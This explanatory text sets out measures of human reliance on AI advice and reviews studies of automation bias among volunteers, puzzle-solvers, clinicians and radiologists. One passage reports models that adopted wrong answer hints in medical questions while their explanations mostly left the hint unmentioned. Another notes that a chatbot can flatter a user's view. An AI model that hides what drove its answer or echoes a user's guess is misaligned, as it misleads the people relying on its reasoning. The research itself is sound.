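If the volunteer first estimates a weekly payment at £80, the chatbot suggests £120 and she settles on £110, the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews these measures and notes that the weight of advice is informative only for numerical answers. On a yes-or-no question it can only be 0 or 1, so its average is just the switch fraction.

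Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not take into account whether the advice was right. If the correct payment was £85, the volunteer's move to £110 made her answer much worse, but the weight is still 0.75. The vertical bars in the formula also remove the direction of the move. A volunteer who distrusted the chatbot so much that she lowered her estimate to £50 would also get 0.75. Leaving out the bars gives −0.75, which at least shows that she moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the initial answer equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes in the final answer can produce huge values.

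### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for both the person's initial answer and whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that a person accepts after starting with a wrong answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects after starting with a right answer.

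RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ questions where only the AI was right = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ questions where only the person was right = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

Someone who always relied appropriately would score 1 on both. The gaps below 1 are the rates of underreliance (15 of 60) and overreliance (12 of 20). Schemmer and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, leave out questions where the person's initial answer matched the advice.

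The two rates also show why the volunteer scored lower than the chatbot. Each time she rightly keeps her own answer, she gains a question that the chatbot would have got wrong. Each time she wrongly keeps it, she loses one that the chatbot would have got right. She therefore does better than the chatbot only if

RSR × questions where only the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × questions where only the AI was right

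The left side is 0.40 × 20 = 8 and the right side is 0.25 × 60 = 15, so she finishes 7 questions, or 3.5 percentage points, behind the chatbot. To beat it without getting better at rejecting errors, she would have to switch to its answer on at least 53 of the 60 questions instead of 45. Meeting this inequality guarantees only that she beats the AI, although Schemmer and colleagues present it as the condition for beating both the AI and the person working alone. To beat her own unaided score, she must also gain more questions from right advice than she loses from wrong advice. She meets that condition, with 45 gains and 12 losses.

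Schemmer and colleagues measured RAIR and RSR in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. They analysed data from 199 participants, who each judged 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw an explanation highlighting the words that most influenced the prediction. RAIR was 0.30 without the explanation and 0.39 with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 0.72 without it and 0.69 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Assisted accuracy was 54% without it and 56% with it, again not a significant difference, so an evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have missed the explanation's possible effect on reliance on right advice.

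RAIR and RSR can be very uncertain because they use only some of the questions. The volunteer answered 200 questions, but her RSR depends on 20 of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. Campagner and colleagues make the same objection to all measures of this kind. The charity could pool every volunteer's answers, but people who often disagree with the chatbot would count for more. Averaging the volunteers' individual rates weights people equally, but some of those rates will depend on two or three questions, and a volunteer whose first answer was never right when the chatbot's advice was wrong has no RSR. The charity should decide which average to use before it sees the data.

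### Readiness to switch and ability to tell

A high RSR can reflect stubbornness as well as good judgement. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 0.72 among participants who saw no explanation as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong. However, those participants rejected 70% of the right advice that would have corrected them and 72% of the wrong advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

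Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise. It separately measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong and how readily she accepts advice in general. Here the signal is right advice, and switching counts as detecting it. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice the volunteer switches to, which is her RAIR of 0.75. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice she switches to, which is 1 − RSR, or 0.60.

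The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% is at 0, 60% at 0.25 and 75% at 0.67. The ability to tell right from wrong is called sensitivity, and the readiness to accept is called the criterion:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) = 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)) = −½ × (0.67 + 0.25) = −0.46

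A sensitivity of 0 means a person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The volunteer's sensitivity is only slightly above 0. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting advice. For the hotel reviews, the average rates give a sensitivity of about 0.04 without the explanation and 0.23 with it. These figures are rough because they come from group averages.

Suppose the charity adds a warning label that makes the volunteer more cautious but no better at spotting errors. If her criterion moves to 0, she will accept 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. Her RSR rises from 0.40 to 0.58, so the label would look like a success in a study that reports only overreliance. But her RAIR falls from 0.75 to 0.58, and her accuracy falls from 76.5% to about 73%.

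The volunteer would do better with a criterion that favors accepting advice than with a neutral one, because the chatbot is right on three-quarters of the questions where the two disagree. With a sensitivity of 0.42, she would do best by accepting nearly everything, which would give her the chatbot's score of 80%. To score much higher, she would need to get better at telling right advice from wrong. With a sensitivity of 2 and the best criterion for it, she would score about 85%.

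These calculations assume that the evidence for right and wrong advice follows two normal curves of equal width, which can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate for one person. The volunteer's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so she may be unable to tell right advice from wrong. If someone accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong, z is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count.

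### Relying too much or choosing the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure reliance by how much it lowers performance. Their scale runs from the rational baseline, which is the better of the two solo scores, to the rational benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score. For the volunteer, the baseline is 80%, and the benchmark is 90% if the questions contain enough clues to show which answer is right every time.

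Guo and colleagues' "reliance level" equals the switch fraction, so the volunteer's is 71%. With perfect clues, the ideal decision-maker follows the chatbot on the 60 questions where only the chatbot is right, for a reliance level of 75%. By this definition, the volunteer slightly underrelies on the chatbot.

To separate the causes of her shortfall, Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the volunteer does, but who chooses the best questions on which to do so. This person would use all 57 switches on right advice and score 88.5%. The volunteer's shortfall then has two parts:

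reliance loss = 90% − 88.5% = 1.5 points

discrimination loss = 88.5% − 76.5% = 12 points

Reliance loss is the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the cost of following it on the wrong questions. (Guo and colleagues divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 points here, to get 0.15 and 1.2.)

The volunteer could gain more than the 1.5-point reliance loss by changing how often she follows the chatbot. If she followed it every time, she would gain 3.5 points. The reliance loss is smaller because it is calculated for someone who chooses perfectly when to follow the chatbot, and such a person should sometimes overrule it. The volunteer can barely tell when the chatbot is wrong, so she loses more points than she gains by overruling it.

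The size of the discrimination loss also depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a benefit rule changed this year. The volunteer and the chatbot disagree on 80 questions. Of these, 20 concern changed rules, and the volunteer is right on 14 of them. The chatbot is right on 54 of the other 60. A decision-maker who uses this clue follows the chatbot only on unchanged rules and scores 84%. Against that benchmark, the volunteer's reliance loss is 1.2 points and her discrimination loss is 6.3 points, about half the earlier figure.

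In a real study, nobody knows exactly which clues are available, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on how well an ideal decision-maker could do. For the upper limit, they let the ideal decision-maker treat every case as unique, which in effect gives it the answers. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find whether the person or the AI does better in each group, and use held-out data to check that the groups are not too small.

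Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not address the main problem.

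In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no explanation could have helped people beat the AI by much. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first seems to have brought people closer to following the AI at the right rate without helping them choose when to follow it. These reanalyses mainly use the upper limit, which exaggerates discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

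The method covers only a choice between two existing answers, so it doesn't apply if the volunteer combines her answer with the chatbot's to produce a third. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether she misjudges the chatbot's accuracy or her own, and the two errors would call for different training.

### Why good decisions don't prove good reliance

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often treat reliance and decision quality as the same thing, although people can reach the same accuracy by relying on an AI in opposite ways. The table adds two volunteers with the same initial answers and advice as the first. The last column shows their accuracy if an update made the chatbot worse, so that it and the volunteer were each right on 60% of questions, including 40 that the other got wrong, assuming the volunteers'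 RAIR and RSR stayed the same.

| Volunteer | Switches to right advice | Keeps right answer against wrong advice | Accuracy now | Accuracy after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 60 | 8 of 20 | 76.5% | 63% |
| Cautious | 33 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 76.5% | 71% |
| Compliant | 53 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 76.5% | 58% |

All three volunteers are equally accurate now. The compliant volunteer accepts every wrong answer, and after the update she would do worse than if she worked alone. The cautious volunteer rejects every wrong answer and would benefit most from encouragement to accept more advice. If a trial recorded only their accuracy, the charity would have no reason to train them differently.

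Schoeffer and colleagues study settings in which people see the AI's answer from the start, so they measure reliance as agreement with the AI. For each level of agreement, they calculate the range of accuracy a person could achieve. The original volunteer's final answers differ from the chatbot's on 23 questions. She would have scored 68.5% if the chatbot had been right on all 23, and 91.5% if it had been wrong on all 23. The upper figure is above 90% because the calculation includes cases where she rejects a wrong answer that she had also given herself. The chatbot was right on 15 of the 23 and wrong on 8, so she scored 76.5%.

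A person who rejects too much advice cannot beat the AI. The chatbot is wrong on only 40 questions, so a volunteer who rejects 80 answers can at best correct 40 errors and lose 40 right answers, which only matches the chatbot's score. With an AI that is 80% accurate, a person must follow it more than 60% of the time to have any chance of beating it. With a 90% accurate AI, the person must follow it more than 80% of the time.

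Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score from 0 to 1 for where a person falls within the possible range. The volunteer's is (76.5 − 68.5) ÷ (91.5 − 68.5) = 0.35. The formula includes the AI's accuracy, although they claim that this accuracy doesn't influence the score, which would make it suitable for comparing studies. Someone who rejected 23 of the chatbot's 200 answers at random would score 0.20 on average, because 20% of its answers are wrong. If 40% were wrong, the same person would average 0.40. Evaluators should therefore report the score that guessing would produce alongside the real one.

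Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, in which participants followed an AI's advice 86% to 88% of the time, although the advice was right in only 67% of cases. Whether participants saw static or interactive explanations, their accuracy was about 61%, roughly what they would have achieved by rejecting advice at random.

Luck can also make a person seem to improve on the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 questions, and a person who can't tell when it is wrong follows its answer on 7 of the 10. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. Longer tests don't always remove the problem. If an AI is right on 60 of 100 questions, someone who follows 95 of its answers, chosen at random, has about a 31% chance of scoring higher. A small lead over the AI is therefore poor evidence that a person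 has spotted its errors.

Researchers define "overreliance" and "underreliance" differently, which can cause confusion. For Schoeffer and colleagues, a person overrelies if she follows the AI more often than it is right. The original volunteer agrees with the chatbot on 88.5% of questions and the chatbot is right on 80%, so she overrelies by that definition. She underrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition, with the 90% benchmark. Schemmer and colleagues count individual decisions and find 12 cases of overreliance and 15 of underreliance. If an evaluator publishes those counts and how often each could have occurred, readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

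### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues define influence as an AI's capacity to change a user's mind or how she feels about a decision, including her confidence in it. Their framework combines existing measures with new ones. They applied it to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The table shows some of the measures with the original volunteer's results.

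| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | Changed answers ÷ all advice given | 0.285 |
| Dominance orientation | (Changes for the better − changes for the worse) ÷ all changes | 0.58 |
| Decision impact | Odds of a right final answer ÷ odds of a right initial answer | 2.17 |
| Number of decisions needed | Assisted decisions for each mistake avoided | 6 |
| Self-anchoring bias | Odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice ÷ odds of switching to right advice | 0.28 |
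| Influence index | Chance-corrected agreement with the AI after the advice − the same before it | 0.57 |

The odds in the self-anchoring measure use all 200 questions as the total. The calculation of the influence index uses Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, and assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The volunteer's raw agreement with the chatbot rises from 60% to 88.5%, and her kappa from 0.20 to 0.77.

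In the medical studies, agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the highest influence index was only 0.27, for X-rays. Much of the agreement must therefore have existed before the clinicians saw the advice. The self-anchoring figure for MRI scans was 6.94, meaning clinicians kept a wrong reading despite right advice far more often than they switched to the right one. They therefore gained little from the AI on cases where it could have helped, which an agreement score would not have shown.

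Some of these measures can still overstate how well users judge when to change their answers. The volunteer's dominance orientation is 0.58, but someone who switched at random would score 0.50 on average, because the chatbot is right on 75% of the questions where they disagree. Dominance strength also depends on how often the person and the AI disagree. The volunteer disagreed with the chatbot on only 80 of 200 questions, so her dominance strength could not have exceeded 0.40 if she changed only those answers. Campagner and colleagues prefer measures that use all the decisions because these usually have narrower confidence intervals, but RAIR and RSR show more directly how a person responds when the advice conflicts with her own answer.

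Campagner and colleagues also criticise Schemmer and colleagues' combined measure, "appropriateness of reliance", for allowing only the values 0 and 1, but they seem to have misread the definition. Schemmer and colleagues define the measure as the pair of RSR and RAIR, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and use a separate yes-or-no label for whether the team beats both of its members.

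### Conversations and long texts

To calculate these measures, an evaluator needs an initial answer, a single piece of advice, a final answer and an answer key. The charity's volunteers may never produce data in this form. One of them might ask the chatbot what a caller can claim after losing a job, mention halfway through that the caller also looks after a parent, and then write the caller a letter. The second question may already reflect the chatbot's first reply, so the evaluator has no independent initial answer to compare with the letter. Even a choice between two options can be hard to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model may argue for both without recommending either.

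For writing, coding and planning, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring reliance by counting the words, tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) or suggestions that a person adopts from the model's output. Software can count words easily, but the count may have little to do with harm. Suppose the chatbot drafts a 200-word letter with ten factual claims, one of which, a savings limit, is out of date. One volunteer keeps 190 words and corrects the limit. Another rewrites the letter, keeping only 40 of the original words, but repeats the old limit. By word count, the first volunteer relied on the chatbot almost five times as much, but only the second overrelied on it, because she accepted the wrong limit.

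Counting claims is more useful because it shows that both volunteers adopted nine right claims and the second also adopted a wrong one. With enough letters, the charity could calculate separate adoption rates for right and wrong claims, though people would have to recognise the same claim in different words. The charity should also give more weight to serious errors, since a wrong deadline could cost a caller months of payments and a misspelt office name probably wouldn't.

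Adoption rates have the same weakness as agreement, because a volunteer might have included a claim without the chatbot's help. Letters from volunteers who used only the handbook would show how often that happens, but not which chatbot users would have made the same mistake without it.

Counting adopted claims also misses what the chatbot left out. If the chatbot treats the call as a question about unemployment, the volunteer may never ask about support for carers, and her letter will contain no false claim to count. The charity's specialists could list the points a good letter should cover, then compare how often letters written with and without the chatbot include them.

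Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by the user's outcome, which helps with questions that have no answer key. But two of the questions they suggest, "Did the user achieve their goal?" and "Was user well-being preserved?", can have different answers. A user who wants reassurance may get it from a flattering chatbot and feel worse a month later. Before the study begins, the evaluator therefore has to choose which outcome to measure and when.

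Defining reliance by outcomes also brings back the problem that Schoeffer and colleagues describe. If 70% of callers receive the money they are entitled to, the volunteers may have corrected the chatbot's errors or copied answers that were usually right. Comparing outcomes with those of a similar group without the chatbot can show whether giving it to volunteers helped callers. Explaining the result also requires a record of which claims the volunteers kept, changed or rejected.

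Ibrahim and colleagues proposed these measures in a position paper but did not test them. Before using claim counts in a full study, the charity should have two people independently score the same 20 or so letters. If the scorers often disagree about whether a volunteer adopted a claim, the charity needs clearer scoring rules before it can interpret a difference between volunteers.

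## Measuring how AI advice biases users and raters

The charity's reliance figures show how often volunteers accept the chatbot's wrong advice, but not why. One volunteer may trust a computer over the handbook, while another may have fixed on the first number she read and would have done the same had it come from a colleague. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to change one feature of the advice at a time.

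### Types of bias and how to isolate them

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or errors of omission. A volunteer makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by giving a caller a deadline that the chatbot got wrong. She makes an error of omission when she misses something, such as support for carers, because the chatbot didn't mention it.

Researchers can test for errors of commission by replacing a true claim in the chatbot's answer with a false one, and for errors of omission by deleting a true claim. Both tests need a comparison group that works without the chatbot, because people also make mistakes unaided.

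Other biases can produce the same wrong answer as automation bias. The table shows what to vary and what to hold constant to isolate each one.

| Bias | What the volunteer does | What researchers vary | What they hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Gives advice extra weight because a machine produced it | Whether the label says "chatbot" or "experienced colleague" | The advice and the stated accuracy of its source |
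| Anchoring | Stays close to the first figure she saw, even an irrelevant one | Whether a random figure is high or low | The case and the evidence |
| Confirmation bias | Accepts what fits her own view with less scrutiny | Whether the advice matches her initial answer | The strength of the argument |
| Pull of fluent text | Believes an answer because it is long, polished or assured | The wording | The claims |
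| Pull of agreeable text | Believes an answer because it flatters her or takes her side | Whether the reply praises her reasoning | The claims |

Anchoring is easy to mistake for trust in the chatbot. Suppose the charity shows half its volunteers the number 4 and half the number 12, tells them all that the number was drawn at random, and then asks how many weeks a type of claim takes. If their estimates average 6 and 8 weeks, the 8-week gap between the random numbers has produced a 2-week gap between the estimates, a pull of 25%. If the same numbers labelled as the chatbot's estimates produce averages of 5 and 11 weeks, the pull is 75%. Anchoring could account for a third of that, and the rest comes from the belief that the chatbot knows something, which may or may not be a mistake.

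A chatbot can reinforce a user's confirmation bias by agreeing with her. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added hints such as "The correct answer is option B". Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in about half of these cases.

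A volunteer who includes her own guess in the question may therefore get a reply that argues for it, and mistake that reply for independent support. The rates may be lower for guesses, because a user's guess is a weaker hint than one that claims to give the correct answer. The charity can measure how a guess affects the chatbot's replies by sending it each question with and without one. It can then show each reply to different volunteers who share that guess, to see how much the chatbot's agreement adds to their confidence.

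### Wrong advice on reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people think it costs 10p.

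Participants with access to a GPT-4o chatbot could open it beside each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people in a laboratory had access to the chatbot and 121 did not.

People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it.

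An *Ars Technica* article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reported that people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time. That figure pools all three experiments and, like the 79.8%, counts only puzzles on which people had opened the chatbot. The table shows how the rate changes with the denominator.

| What is counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
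| Wrong advice followed, first experiment | Puzzles with wrong advice where people opened the chatbot | 79.8% |
| Wrong advice followed, all experiments | The same | 73.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, with payment and feedback | The same | 57.9% |
| Wrong advice followed, first experiment | All puzzles with wrong advice | 42% |
| Right answers lost, first experiment | All puzzles with wrong advice | 14 points |

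The 42% is the share of these puzzles on which people opened the chatbot (52.8%) multiplied by the share of those on which they followed its wrong advice (79.8%). The 14-point loss is the difference between 45.8% and 31.5%. It is much smaller than 42% because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves, so many would have given it anyway. Assuming the chatbot does no harm when nobody opens it, the whole loss comes from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people did, and amounts to about 27 points there. So of every 80 times people followed wrong advice, they would otherwise have answered correctly about 27 times.

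Participants were also more accurate overall with the chatbot, although it was wrong about half the time. Their accuracy averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), about 5 points above the group without it. Their confidence rose more, from 65.3% to 77.0%.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit). Payment and feedback had more effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the control group, and right advice 92% of the time, compared with 88%. Their signal detection sensitivity was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling right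 advice from wrong, not merely more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both.

Shaw and Nave infer "surrender", which is a mental process, from participants' answers. They therefore count a participant as having surrendered even if that person worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer on their own and then found that the chatbot agreed. Recording an answer before participants consult the chatbot would distinguish that person from someone who never tried.

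### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A volunteer on an advice line who isn't sure can decline to answer, and "I don't know, let me ask a specialist" is often the best reply. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how access to AI affects that choice.

All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably produce a made-up answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all of them incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants could query it live. In the next three, those who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers saved from the first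 experiment. In the last experiment, participants saw a saved answer whether they wanted it or not.

Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions people declined to answer and the percentage they got right.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
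|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, whether or not people asked for the advice. It also made people much more confident. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

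Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when they had AI. The second half of that prediction failed in all three experiments. In experiments 3 and 4, money raised the share of questions that AI users declined by about 6 points, which still left them far below people without AI. Its clearer effect was on how people used the advice. In experiment 3, AI users asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it was not, and they got more answers right. (One sentence in the paper says that in experiment 4 money helped only people without AI, but the paper's own figures show the reverse.)

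The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than the fall in "I don't know" answers. The scoring accepted vague answers, so "a car" counted as right for a question about the vehicle a character drives. A participant who copied the model's "Fiat 500" gave a more specific answer and presumably got no credit. Participants without AI may also have looked answers up, but the researchers did not record whether they did. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from about 28% to 9%, but both probably contribute.

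People without AI declined only 17% of questions in experiment 2, about half the rate in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged people to guess rather than say "I don't know", and they dropped the rating from experiment 3. They also tried using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check their classification of the replies, but found both unreliable at this and relied on two human coders.

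The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these experiments show how people respond to wrong advice but not how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. In experiment 3, without money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose 47 points, from 40% to 87%. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was wrong on 2% of questions, its errors would add about one wrong answer per 100 questions. On the other 98, people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" would mostly give right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Newer models also did better on the same films. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

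### Wrong advice given to doctors

Professionals might resist wrong advice better, particularly if they have been trained in how language models fail. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

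Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

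Doctors who received unchanged AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in scores on those cases was about 23 points. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

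The trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but it had no group without advice. If similar doctors would have scored 73% on their own, the same as the group with flawed advice, then the flawed advice did no net harm and the whole gap comes from good advice helping the other group. If they would have scored 85%, the same as the group with good advice, the whole gap is harm from the flawed advice. The trial's conclusion that the errors degraded performance through automation bias requires an unaided score at or near 85%.

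*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger differences among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

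| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This study, too, compared ratings made with right and wrong advice, so the difference between them combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

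A test of automation bias has to look at cases where the AI was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, in which researchers compared doctors' clinical notes from consultations with and without chatbot support. A classifier could not tell the notes apart much better than chance, and the paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But if those assessments usually matched what doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look the same even if doctors had copied the chatbot. Adopting a few wrong assessments would also change the notes too little for a classifier to detect.

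### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person who follows wrong advice may still have made a sensible choice. Suppose a volunteer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a chatbot on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, only the chatbot will be right on about 285, and only the volunteer on about 35, so the chatbot is right in 89% of their disagreements. If she can't tell from the question which of them is right, her best policy is to follow the chatbot every time. An evaluator who looked only at the chatbot's wrong answers would find that she accepted all of them, even though she had followed the best policy available to her.

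The radiologists also had some reason to defer. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, someone with no earlier opinion of the system could reasonably estimate a 92% chance that the next one would be correct (11 in 12, from a standard method that adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record). That is higher than the radiologists' own accuracy, which was about 80% even when the suggestions were correct. But they could also see the mammogram, which weakens their case for deferring.

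Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design removes this objection, because delegating to an AI that is usually wrong cannot be sensible. But whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person knows at the time, and participants had no indication from the procedure that the advice was bad. When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who believed that the AI was right about films 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents per answer. In experiment 3, AI users with money at stake lost an average of 6 cents per question. They badly misjudged the AI, but that doesn't show that their rule for deciding when to answer was faulty.

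The effect of money is better evidence against them. Ten cents should not change anyone's opinion of how accurate the AI is, yet it made participants ask for advice less often and get more answers right. Some of them evidently had doubts, or knowledge of their own, that they didn't bother to use when no money was at stake.

A no-advice arm helps to separate bias from reasonable deference. It shows how many people give the same wrong answer unaided, and comparing them with the advised group shows how many errors the advice caused. The comparison can't show whether following the advice was unreasonable, since someone who defers to a 95% accurate chatbot will also make some errors they would have avoided alone.

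Giving people the same advice under different labels tests whether they defer to it because it comes from a machine. The charity could attribute identical answers to the chatbot for some volunteers and to an experienced colleague for others. It must also tell both groups the same thing about the source's accuracy, for example that it was right on 90 of the last 100 questions. Otherwise volunteers may follow the chatbot more because they think it is more accurate, which may be true. None of the experiments above varied the label, so they measure deference to advice from an AI but can't show that the same advice from a person would have misled people less.

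The most direct test is to show people evidence that contradicts the AI's advice. The charity could display the relevant line of the handbook next to the chatbot's answer and ask the volunteer to type the handbook's figure before she replies to the caller. If she types "13 weeks" but tells the caller "26 weeks" because the chatbot said so, she can't have been avoiding the effort of checking. She might still have a reason to believe the chatbot, such as suspecting that the handbook is out of date, so the instructions should say that it is current.

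By these standards, Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the best evidence of bias here. Each puzzle contained everything needed to check the answer, often with a single subtraction. Participants in the incentive group earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle if they had been wrong, yet they followed wrong advice 58% of the time. With only seven puzzles, though, they had little time to learn how unreliable the chatbot was, and some would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot's advice.

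### Whether the bias outlasts the AI

An AI's mistakes could keep doing harm after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people do a simulated medical classification task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had used the AI kept making the same errors when they later did the task alone.

Taking on an AI's bias differs from losing a skill through lack of practice, which Shaw and Nave mention when discussing doctors who use AI during endoscopies. A doctor who is out of practice may make more mistakes of every kind, whereas someone who has taken on an AI's bias makes the same particular mistakes as the AI. The participants were not necessarily careless, because a person who sees a system classify many cases may learn the wrong rule from it, much as a trainee learns from a mistaken teacher.

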